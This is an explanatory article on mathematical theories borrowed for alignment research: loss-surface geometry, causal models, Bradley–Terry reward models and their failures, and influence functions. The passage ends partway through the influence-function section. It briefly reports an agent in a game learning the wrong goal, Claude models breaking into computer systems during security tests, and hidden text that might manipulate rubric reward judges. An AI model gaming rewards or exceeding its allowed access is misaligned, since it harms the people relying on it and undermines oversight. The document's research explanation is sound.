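# Established academic theories used in AI alignment research

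## Background: trained networks, loss surfaces and causal models

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Statisticians, game theorists, decision analysts and epidemiologists developed much of its mathematics before the field existed. Alignment researchers later adapted it to neural networks, the functions that current AI systems run on, which have up to trillions of adjustable numbers.

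Researchers need such tools because nobody writes down what a neural network should do. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, and an automatic process does the rest. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers then have to find out what training taught the model and from which examples, which internal parts compute a given behaviour, and, if the model acts as an agent, what it has reason to do. Good test scores only partly answer these questions. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to move right, and its scores could not distinguish this from learning to collect the coin until the coin was moved. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur,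 Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard testing cannot assure safety because two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways. Leading companies also face this difficulty. In 2026, Anthropic investigated how some of its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It could not trace one model's biased reasoning to a single cause in training, and its analyses of the models' internals gave only weak hints.

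Other fields had already put similar questions into precise form. Statisticians had asked how an estimate would change without one of its data points, and epidemiologists had asked how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Proof also appeals to alignment researchers because the cases that matter are often ones nobody thought to test, and a theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions.

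### Theorem, assumptions, estimand, estimator

Researchers take four things from another field: a theorem, the assumptions used to prove it, a quantity to measure, and a procedure that computes a number. Statisticians call the quantity the estimand and the procedure the estimator. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define an estimand as a quantity that would answer the question of interest if we could compute it exactly. An estimator approximates the estimand from data.

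In an opinion poll, the estimand is the share of voters who favour a candidate, and the estimator is the share among the thousand people the pollster asked. The theorem bounds the likely gap between the two at about three percentage points, on the assumption that the pollster chose the thousand at random.

Any of these can fail separately. If the pollster takes volunteers, the assumption fails. The theorem remains true but no longer applies, and the published figure may be right or wrong. If a newspaper wants to know who will win in November but the poll asks how people would vote in March, the sampling is sound but the estimand is wrong. If a clerk guesses the share from the heights of two piles of forms, the estimator has changed, even if the sample is good. The theorem can also fail to cover the reported figure when every assumption holds. If the pollster surveys fifty towns and reports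 the one with the highest figure, the bound does not cover that figure's error, because it applies only to a town picked in advance.

### A model with two parameters

Training adjusts a network's parameters, also called weights, to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly the network fits its data. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word.

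A model with only two parameters is enough to show why classical theory has trouble here. It computes y = a·b·x: multiply the input by a, then by b. This is a two-layer network with one neuron and no nonlinearity. Give it a single training example, input 1 with correct output 1, and the squared-error loss is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

The loss is zero at (1, 1), (2, ½), (−1, −1) and every other pair with ab = 1. These pairs lie along a hyperbola, and all of them compute the same function, y = x, so no further data could distinguish them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls a model identifiable if different parameters always produce different distributions of observable data. In the toy model, the product ab is identifiable, but a and b individually are not.

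Training reduces the loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. The gradient is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. In this example, it is (2b(ab − 1), 2a(ab − 1)). The multiplier is called the step size. From (2, 1), where the loss is 1, one step of size 0.1 leads to (1.8, 0.6), where the loss is 0.0064. Real training sets are too large to compute the full gradient at every step, so the usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a noisy estimate computed from a random batch of examples.

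With the same data, the starting point alone determines which of the perfect solutions the procedure reaches. Moon (2026), in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization*, recalls the classical fact that, in models of this form, the difference a² − b² never changes if the steps are infinitely small. A run from (2, 1) therefore ends near (1.82, 0.55), and a run from (1, 2) ends near (0.55, 1.82).

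Much of classical optimisation theory excludes such surfaces by assuming convexity. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every point where a convex loss has zero gradient is a global minimum. The toy loss is not convex. The point (0, 0) is halfway between the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the loss there is 1. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, even though the point is not a solution.

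The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature at a point. At (1, 1) all four of its entries equal 2. The curvature is 4 in the direction where a and b increase equally, and 0 in the direction tangent to the hyperbola, where one increases as the other decreases. Because only one direction is curved, the matrix has rank one and no inverse. Many classical formulas need that inverse to predict how far the best parameters move when the data change slightly. They divide the change in the gradient by the curvature, which is zero in the flat direction.

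The curvature also varies among solutions that behave identically. By a lemma in *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026), the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the curvature in the steepest direction) grows in proportion to a² + b² along the hyperbola. For the toy loss it is 4 at (1, 1), 8.5 at (2, ½) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). The usual proofs that gradient descent converges require a step size below 2 divided by that eigenvalue, which is 0.5 at (1, 1) and about 0.01 at (10, 0.1). A run with step size 0.1 that starts close to (10, 0.1) therefore moves away from a perfect fit. With a step size above 0.5, no solution on the curve is stable, and by a result that Moon quotes from Liang and Montúfar, gradient descent then almost never converges to any of them.

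Modern training regularly violates the condition in those proofs. Gan recounts that Cohen and colleagues found the largest eigenvalue climbs past the threshold and then hovers around it, while the loss fluctuates but falls in the long run. Gan proves convergence in this regime for losses that depend on a product of two parameters, given a different condition on the higher derivatives. The usual loss for yes-or-no classification satisfies this condition.

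Larger networks also have flat directions. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) finds that for a chain of any number of multiplied parameters, the Hessian at a global minimum still has rank one, so a chain of a hundred has one curved direction and ninety-nine flat ones. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) states that the Hessian of a many-layered network with nonlinearities has no inverse at an optimum, provided the network can represent the true relation exactly. A model is called singular if different parameters give the same behaviour or if its curvature matrix has no inverse. Flat directions also bear on how well a model predicts new data, which is the subject of singular learning theory.

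### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The model's components read from the stream and write to it by adding their output.

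Each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: in a sentence that begins "The keys on the table", a head could carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the place where the model must choose between "is" and "are". The other kind, the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), is a small ordinary network that works on each position separately. If h₀ is the stream at the start and hₖ the stream after layer k, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

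hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP block).

After the last layer, the stream is the initial vector plus everything the components added. A final matrix turns this sum into a score for each possible next token.

Outputs add up and stay in the stream unless something later cancels them, so a head in an early layer can directly affect a component dozens of layers later. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as a graph with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an arrow wherever the output of one can contribute to another. The arrows never form a loop. Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of models, search this graph for circuits, which are small subgraphs responsible for a particular behaviour. The values that flow along the arrows are called activations. They change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

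### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph also consists of nodes joined by arrows that form no loops, but each arrow must run from a cause to something that depends on it directly. A structural causal model adds an equation for each node that determines its value from its causes and from background conditions that the model doesn't explain.

In an example garden, it rains one day in four. The gardener runs the sprinkler exactly on the days without rain, and the grass is wet if it rains or the sprinkler runs. Rain is the background condition, and the two equations are sprinkler = not rain and wet = rain or sprinkler. The question "How likely is the grass to be wet with the sprinkler off?" can be read in three ways, each with a different answer.

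Someone who observes that the sprinkler is off can infer rain, so the grass is wet with probability 1. If someone instead shuts the water valve every morning, whatever the weather, doing so reveals nothing about rain, and the grass is wet with probability ¼. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this framework, writes the second case as do(sprinkler = off). The do-operation replaces the sprinkler's own equation with the chosen value and leaves all other equations alone. The third reading is a counterfactual about a particular day. The sprinkler ran today and the grass is wet; would it have been wet if the sprinkler had been off? To answer this, one first works out the background conditions from what happened (the sprinkler ran, so there was no rain), then intervenes, then recomputes with the same background. With no rain and the sprinkler off, the grass would have been wet with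 probability 0.

Pearl arranges association, intervention and counterfactuals in a ladder, in which evidence at one level is not enough to justify a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to language models that refuse harmful requests. Finding that certain activations predict refusal establishes an association. Showing that replacing those activations changes the refusal rate requires an intervention. A counterfactual claim identifies which change in activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with. In a pilot study, the same researchers reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their methods support. They inferred the strength of each claim largely from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which the papers' writers may have used only out of habit.

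Neural networks are well suited to causal experiments because every equation is known, and anyone with access to the model can overwrite any activation and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged. Choosing the variables for a causal model is harder. The architecture provides a graph of attention heads and blocks, but a researcher who wants to make claims about refusal or honesty has to argue that some set of activations represents it.

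Causal graphs can also describe agents. If a gardener runs a sprinkler to keep the grass green, a causal influence diagram marks the sprinkler as a decision node and the greenness of the grass as a utility node. Researchers can then ask what the agent would do if someone changed the mechanisms around it.

Alignment researchers have taken over six bodies of theory in particular:

| Borrowed theory | Original field and purpose | New use in alignment |
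|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry and related models of choice | Statistics of paired comparisons: ranking items from judgements about which of two is better | Training a reward model, a network that scores responses, on human comparisons |
| Influence functions | Robust statistics: measuring how far a single observation can sway an estimate | Estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour |
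| Shapley value | Cooperative game theory: dividing a joint gain among the players | Dividing credit for an output or a performance score among input features or training examples |
| Singular learning theory | Bayesian statistics: working out how singular models learn as data accumulate | Measuring the effective complexity of a trained network and following it through training |
| Influence diagrams with causal graphs | Decision analysis and causal inference: laying out choices under uncertainty and predicting the effects of interventions | Working out what an AI agent has an incentive to observe or to control |
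| Causal mediation analysis | Social science and epidemiology: finding how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable | Locating the components of a network that carry a behaviour |

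## Reward models built on the statistics of paired comparisons

Few people could write a formula for a good answer to "Explain my diagnosis in plain words", but most can read two answers and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such choices into a training signal. Raters compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to assign scores that account for the raters' choices. The developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. The step from choices to scores predates the electronic computer and comes from psychology and statistics.

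### Where the logistic curve comes from

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the law of comparative judgment to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as how serious people think a crime is. The law assumes that a person perceives each item's true quality plus random noise, drawn afresh each time from a normal distribution, and picks whichever item seems greater. The closer two items are in quality, the more often the choice between them reverses. If the noise is independent and has standard deviation s for every item, item i beats item j with probability Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/(s√2)), where μ is true quality and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. How often i beats j therefore gives the difference between their qualities as a multiple of s.

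The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had a more practical problem in 1952. They wanted to rank items from experiments in which each judge compares only some of them, two at a time. They gave each item a positive strength u and set the chance that i beats j at uᵢ/(uᵢ + uⱼ). With r = log u, this becomes

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function.

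R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, derived the same formula in 1959 from his choice axiom, under which the ratio between the chances of choosing two items does not depend on what else is on offer. Suppose a diner picks dishes from a long menu with probabilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. If the kitchen runs out of everything except i and j, the ratio of their chances must still be uᵢ to uⱼ. The two chances must also add up to 1, so the diner picks i with probability uᵢ/(uᵢ + uⱼ).

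Thurstone's model of noisy perception also yields the Bradley–Terry formula if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve used to model the largest of many random values. Gumbel noise is the negative logarithm of an exponential waiting time with mean 1. An item's perceived quality, r plus Gumbel noise, is therefore the negative logarithm of a waiting time with rate eʳ, so the item with the shorter wait seems better. If two independent waits have rates α and β, the one with rate α ends first with probability α/(α + β). Substituting the two items' rates gives e^rᵢ/(e^rᵢ + e^rⱼ), the Bradley–Terry probability that item i is preferred to item j.

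After rescaling, the normal and logistic curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so researchers choose between them mainly for convenience. The assumptions behind both curves matter more than this choice. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which the logistic formula holds for human raters. Under these assumptions, every response has one fixed true utility, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between a rater's biases towards two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every pair.

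### The reward-model loss

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the final matrix, which scores possible next tokens, with a linear map to a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The network takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a score r(x, y).

Training looks for the parameters that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. The probability of many independent choices is a product, and its negative logarithm is a sum in which each comparison contributes

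−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, this is logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose three responses to one prompt score 2, 1 and 0. Adjacent responses differ by 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the higher-scoring one. The top and bottom responses differ by 2, which gives 88%. If a rater prefers the top response to the bottom one, the loss is 0.13. If the rater prefers the bottom one, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the two scores towards each other. The gradient on each score has size 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. For this pair, it is 0.12 if the rater prefers the top response and 0.88 if the rater prefers the bottom one. It would be 0.5 if the two scores were equal.

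If the model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred to B, and B a 73% chance of being preferred to C, it must give A an 88% chance of being preferred to C. This constraint makes the formula useful for predicting comparisons that nobody made, but it is also the target of most of the objections.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. Raters normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the data leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. If an answer to a cooking question scores 3 and an answer to a legal question scores 2, this does not show that the cooking answer is better. Nor does a positive score mean that an answer is acceptable. The undetermined constants do no harm in the next stage, when reinforcement learning raises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model,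 because each constant adds the same amount to the score of every response to its prompt. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward network, but it relies on the same choice model.

The unit of the scale is a bigger problem because it comes from the raters' noise. A gap of 1 between two answers means that 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring one, regardless of how much better it is. If 99% of raters prefer an answer with its typing error corrected, the gap is 4.6. If 60% prefer sound medical advice to advice that is subtly dangerous, the gap is only 0.4. Reinforcement learning then averages these numbers as if they measured how much better one answer is than another. Developers want that measurement, but the Bradley–Terry model estimates the log-odds that a rater will notice the improvement and prefer the better answer.

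### From a few players to countless responses

Statisticians developed this theory for small numbers of items that are often compared with each other. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of anonymous language models, still uses it that way. In the data that Sun and colleagues cite, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. Estimating N scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, and the best known methods need about N log³ N; the arena has far more than either amount.

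A dataset for a reward model often has N/2 comparisons for N responses, because each response appears in only one comparison. If each response had a separately fitted score, these data could not determine the scores. Fitting would widen the gap between the winner's and loser's scores in each pair without limit, and no comparison would link one pair to another. The classical theorems on recovering scores therefore do not apply.

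An extension from 1973 makes the method workable. Springall replaced the free scores with a linear function of each item's measured features, so a sports analyst can rate a new team from its line-up before the team has played. A reward model uses a neural network as the function and an embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a text, as the features. Thousands of comparisons between other responses then contribute to the score of a response that no rater has seen.

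Sun and colleagues prove that, as comparisons accumulate, a neural network trained on them can learn preferences that approach the true ones and a reward that approaches the true reward up to an additive constant. Their theorem assumes that the embedding is known and fixed, the true reward is a smooth function of it, and raters' preferences are rarely close to unanimous. It also requires that the network's weights are bounded and mostly zero, and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss.

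The rate of convergence is very slow, however. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks as n^(−k/(k + d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the length of the embedding and k is a constant that grows with the smoothness of the reward. With k = 4 and an embedding of 2,000 numbers, halving the bound would take about 10¹⁵⁰ times as many comparisons. This is the worst case over all smooth functions, and real rewards probably depend on far fewer directions. If so, reward models succeed because of this simpler structure, which the theorem does not assume. The theorem also holds the embedding fixed, whereas developers usually train it together with the score.

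### Whether the order is enough

Sun and colleagues also argue that the Bradley–Terry model does more than is needed to pick the best response. For that purpose, a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, and any increasing transformation of the true reward does this. They propose a simpler procedure that splits up the pairs, labels each response "won" or "lost", and trains any standard classifier to predict the label. The classifier's log-odds of winning serve as the reward.

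The argument holds for best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't fully carry over to reinforcement learning, which maximizes the average score. If three responses score 0, 1 and 2, always giving the middle one earns the same average score as tossing a coin between the best and worst. If they score 0, 1 and 10, their order is unchanged, but the coin toss earns five times as much on average as the middle response.

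Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 training runs. They used three open language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B), each with and without extra fine-tuning, and two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of human raters, with random errors in 5% to 38% of them. They judged each trained reward model by best-of-500 sampling, scored by the same existing models.

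The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as errors increased, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At a fixed level of noise, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Comparing responses to different prompts also produced better reward models than the usual method of comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality, so raters make fewer mistakes when comparing them.

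The simulated raters made mistakes according to a logistic function of the true difference in reward, which is the Bradley–Terry assumption. The classifiers therefore outperformed the Bradley–Terry model on data that fit its assumptions. The experiments don't show what happens when human preferences violate those assumptions, and there are good reasons to think they do. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Lambert observes that RLHF relies on a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that a person whose preferences satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximising a single utility function. In Lambert's view, essentially none of those axioms hold for rated responses, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and can be circular.

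### Preferences that run in circles

Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. No three scores can reproduce these preferences, since A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The best fit gives all three responses the same score. The slope of the total loss with respect to a response's score is the response's predicted wins minus its actual wins, so the two are equal at the best fit. If each pair is compared once, each response wins an average of 0.7 times against one rival and 0.3 times against the other, for a total of 1. Equal scores predict 0.5 wins against each rival, which also total 1. Because the loss is convex in the scores, the only other solutions add the same constant to all three. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, although raters have a clear preference in each.

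A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent, a result known as the Condorcet paradox after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. If a third of the group rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a General Preference Model that can represent cycles. It gives each response a vector of two or more numbers instead of a single score. In two dimensions, the log-odds that i beats j are the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from i to j. Three vectors of length 1 placed 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each response beats the next 70.4% of the time, almost exactly as in the example above. Holding one of the two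 coordinates constant gives the Bradley–Terry model. With enough dimensions, the model can express any table of pairwise log-odds, and it still needs only one network pass per response. A network that reads both responses together can also express cycles, but it must run once per pair.

Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of cyclic preferences, including one in which instruction-following beats honesty, honesty beats helpfulness, and helpfulness beats instruction-following. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while Bradley–Terry models predicted 50% to 63%. No scalar reward could have scored above 67%, because any ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at most two of the three pairs right.

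The gains are smaller on ordinary data. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench's separate pairs of chosen and rejected responses contain no cycles, so the improvement probably comes from the extra flexibility of a vector. Zhang and colleagues also trained language models on the new scores. On AlpacaEval, where another model judges the answers, these models had higher win rates than models trained on Bradley–Terry rewards in all twelve comparisons. Their answers were also longer, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969, and after a correction for length they did worse than the Bradley–Terry models in ten of the twelve.

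A defender of the scalar model can accept that cycles exist and still use the model. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, calling the three equally good is a reasonable summary for a system that must produce one answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly treats the model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, and does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic.

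### Red buses, blue buses and corrected typing errors

Economists know Luce's axiom as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and their standard counterexample is a commuter who takes the car or a red bus with equal probability. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. The axiom keeps the ratio of car to red bus at one to one, and the two buses are equally attractive, so the model predicts a probability of one third for each option. In reality the commuter would still drive half the time and split the other half between the two buses. The mistake lies in the Gumbel derivation's assumption that the noise is independent for each option, since whatever puts the commuter off one bus today also puts them off the other.

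This objection applies only partly to reward models when raters compare just two responses at a time. It applies fully when developers model a ranking of several responses with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats the ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the responses, then the best of those remaining, and so on.

Shared noise can also distort pairwise data. For example, essay B might be a copy of essay A with one typing error corrected, while essay C is quite different. If raters split evenly between A and C, and 99% prefer B to A, the Bradley–Terry model must give A and C the same score, so it predicts that 99% will prefer B to C. In practice, correcting one error would hardly affect a choice between two different essays, and the true figure would stay near 50%. The General Preference Model can represent this pattern too.

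Assuming independence lets developers score a response on its own. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) makes this trade-off explicit for image generation. If a preference between two images depends only on the separate quality of each, a reward model can score one image in isolation, whereas a pairwise model always needs a reference image.

### Near-unanimous preferences

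Under the Bradley–Terry formula, odds multiply along a chain: the odds of i over j are the odds of i over k times the odds of k over j. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows that this makes predictions unstable when some preferences are close to unanimous. In the paper's example, i beats k 99% of the time in the training data, and k beats j 2% of the time. Two trained models reproduce the second figure exactly but miss the first by about one percentage point, with one predicting 99.99% and the other 98.01%. This difference would go unnoticed on the training data. But for the unseen pair, the first model predicts that i beats j 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first model, but the formula gives 99.5%.)

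To look for the same effect in a real language model, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B by direct preference optimization on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. They fixed the preference for one pair at 99%, varied the second from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and left out the third. The model's preference on the missing pair changed from near 0 to near 1 after relatively small changes in the data. Some of these jumps fell outside the region where the theory predicts them. The researchers tentatively attribute this to biases already in the model and difficulties in optimization.

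Xu and Kankanhalli offer two remedies. Developers can soften near-unanimous preferences in the data, but this loses information about what raters firmly reject. They can also collect rankings of three or more responses, which makes the model less sensitive but costs more. The problem is hard to avoid because when a single rater labels a pair, the observed frequency is always 0% or 100%. The gaps between the responses' scores stay finite only because the network shares information between similar responses and training stops early.

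### Raters who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement between raters as noise around one true score for each response, but raters may want different things. Suppose five people each compare every pair of three responses. Three of them rank A first, B second and C last, and the other two rank B first, C second and A last.

| Response | Share of raters who prefer it, summed over its two rivals | Rivals it beats by majority | Fitted Bradley–Terry score |
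|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 1 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 | 0 | −1.24 |

Most raters put A first, and A beats each rival by 60 to 40, but the reward model gives B the highest score and predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, rather than the actual 40%. This happens because the fitted model makes each option's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. When all pairs have the same number of labels, the order of the scores depends only on the sums in the second column. Ranking by these sums is called the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. B gains from its unanimous victory over C, even though most raters put C last and nobody prefers it to B. Without C, the model would put A first.

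Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine their preferences, consider this a serious defect. Many of them require a voting rule to choose the Condorcet winner, a response that beats every rival by majority, when there is one. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF still works well in practice because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. They prove that if exactly one rater labels each pair of responses, the reward model gives its highest score to the Condorcet winner and reproduces the majority ranking, whenever these exist. With one label, each pair contributes a whole win or nothing to a response's score, so the sum of shares becomes a count of rivals beaten. Ranking by that count is the Copeland rule, and a response that beats every rival has the highest possible count.

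With a single label per pair, though, one rater's choice counts as the majority. If a randomly chosen rater labels each pair in the example above, A beats both rivals in the data 36% of the time, B beats both 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal. The theorem guarantees that the reward model follows the labels it is trained on, but those labels can easily misrepresent the raters as a group. The proof also assumes that each response's score can be set independently, which a network does not allow. Xiao and colleagues report an earlier finding by Ge and colleagues that rewards linear in their parameters can still miss a Condorcet winner when trained on majority labels.

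Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of current RLHF "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels. They recommend that developers who can afford several raters per pair take a majority vote on each pair and train on the result. In the example, A would then rank first.

Majority rule may be the wrong goal for a system that answers many people. Xiao and colleagues suggest that if 60% of users prefer one response and 40% another, a fairer model would give the two responses in those proportions. Bradley–Terry scores contain the right ratio in this simple case, since e raised to the difference between the two scores is 1.5, the ratio of 60 to 40. However, Xiao and colleagues prove that reward modelling does not in general preserve the preferences of separate subgroups when those preferences do not fit a single score.

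A further difficulty is that a label records which response won but not why. One rater may have chosen an answer for its accuracy and another for its tone. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a Bradley–Terry model has to infer the reason from statistical patterns, and so tends to pick up surface features that happen to go with winning. Raters could explain their choices in written critiques, but Lambert notes that developers seldom use these extensively because they are harder to collect.

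### The model's place in training in 2026

The Bradley–Terry model remains the default in published work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as the most common kind of reward model, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* presents it as the standard one. In his lecture, Lambert says that almost everyone reduces graded judgements, such as "much better" or "slightly better", to a chosen and a rejected response to fit the Bradley–Terry loss.

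The share of training that relies on paired-comparison reward models has probably shrunk. Developers can reward correctness directly when answers are checkable, as in mathematics or programming, so they need preferences mainly where no right answer exists. Even there, alternatives are becoming more common. Generative reward models write out a judgement in words, and rubric-based ones have a language model compare responses against explicit criteria. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports growing interest in academia and industry. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a rubric judge that averaged 89.4 on four benchmarks, 5.1 points above the best open scalar reward model, and also gave better results as the reward in reinforcement learning. Rubric judges cost more to run, and text hidden in a response might manipulate them. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026)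 combines scalar and generative models to improve efficiency.

Published descriptions of leading models only partly show how much the models depend on preference scores. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models for its V4 series, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the final model learned mainly by matching the specialists' output probabilities. A reward model could have shaped the specialists, but the final stage did not use one. Data from other developers are even scarcer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so outsiders cannot check whether a company's trained model reflects the instructions it gave its raters.

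## Influence functions: from robust statistics to large language models

When a language model does something unexpected, its developers want to know which training texts were responsible. Finding those texts is called training-data attribution. The direct method is to delete a text, train the model again and compare the two versions. Training a large model can cost millions of dollars, so nobody can do this for every text. An influence function uses calculus to estimate the effect of deleting a text without retraining the model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s for small datasets.

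### How far one observation moves an estimate

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied how sensitive an estimate is to small changes in the data. He treated an estimator as a rule that turns a distribution of data into a number, and took its first derivative. This derivative, the influence curve, measures how far the estimate moves per unit of share when a tiny share of extra data is added at some value x. For the mean, the curve is x minus the mean, which has no upper or lower limit, so a single outlier can shift the mean by any amount. The median's curve is flat on either side of the centre, so an outlier has little effect on it.

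*Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) presents a way to check whether a fitted regression depends on a single row of data. The measure, now called Cook's distance, is how far the fitted coefficients move when that row is deleted, relative to their statistical uncertainty. It is the product of how badly the regression fits the row and how much weight the row's predictor values give it.

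Cook applied the measure to a regression of employment on six economic variables for 1947 to 1962. The model fit 1956 worst, but 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, had the largest effect on the estimate. Cook's distance was 0.61 for 1951 and 0.23 for 1956, and deleting 1951 moved the estimate to the edge of its 35% confidence region. An analyst who looked only for large errors would have missed the most influential year.

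Cook could calculate the effect of deleting a row without fitting the regression again, because in least squares that effect follows exactly from the original fit. His measure describes one dataset, whereas Hampel's derivative describes an estimator under an idealised distribution and only approximates the effect of a deletion. Cook (1986) later wrote that for diagnostics of his kind the influence curve "may be more of a hindrance than a help". Machine learning researchers nevertheless adopted a derivative like Hampel's to estimate the effect of deleting training examples, because neural networks have no exact deletion formula.

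### Deriving the formula

Koh and Liang, both at Stanford, adapted this theory to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They took the formula from statistics and credited Cook and his colleague Sanford Weisberg. Their own contribution was to compute it efficiently for models with many parameters and to test it where its assumptions fail.

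Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss R(θ) over n training examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. The new best parameters, θ̂(ε), minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L is the loss on a single example. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0,

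where H is the Hessian of R. Multiplying by the inverse of H gives the influence of z on the parameters:

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

The gradient describes how the example pushes on the parameters. Multiplying it by the inverse Hessian gives the resulting change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the loss on the other data is nearly flat and small where it rises steeply.

Researchers usually care about some output f, such as the loss on a test example or the log-probability of a sentence. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

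df/dε = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so deleting one corresponds to ε = −1/n.

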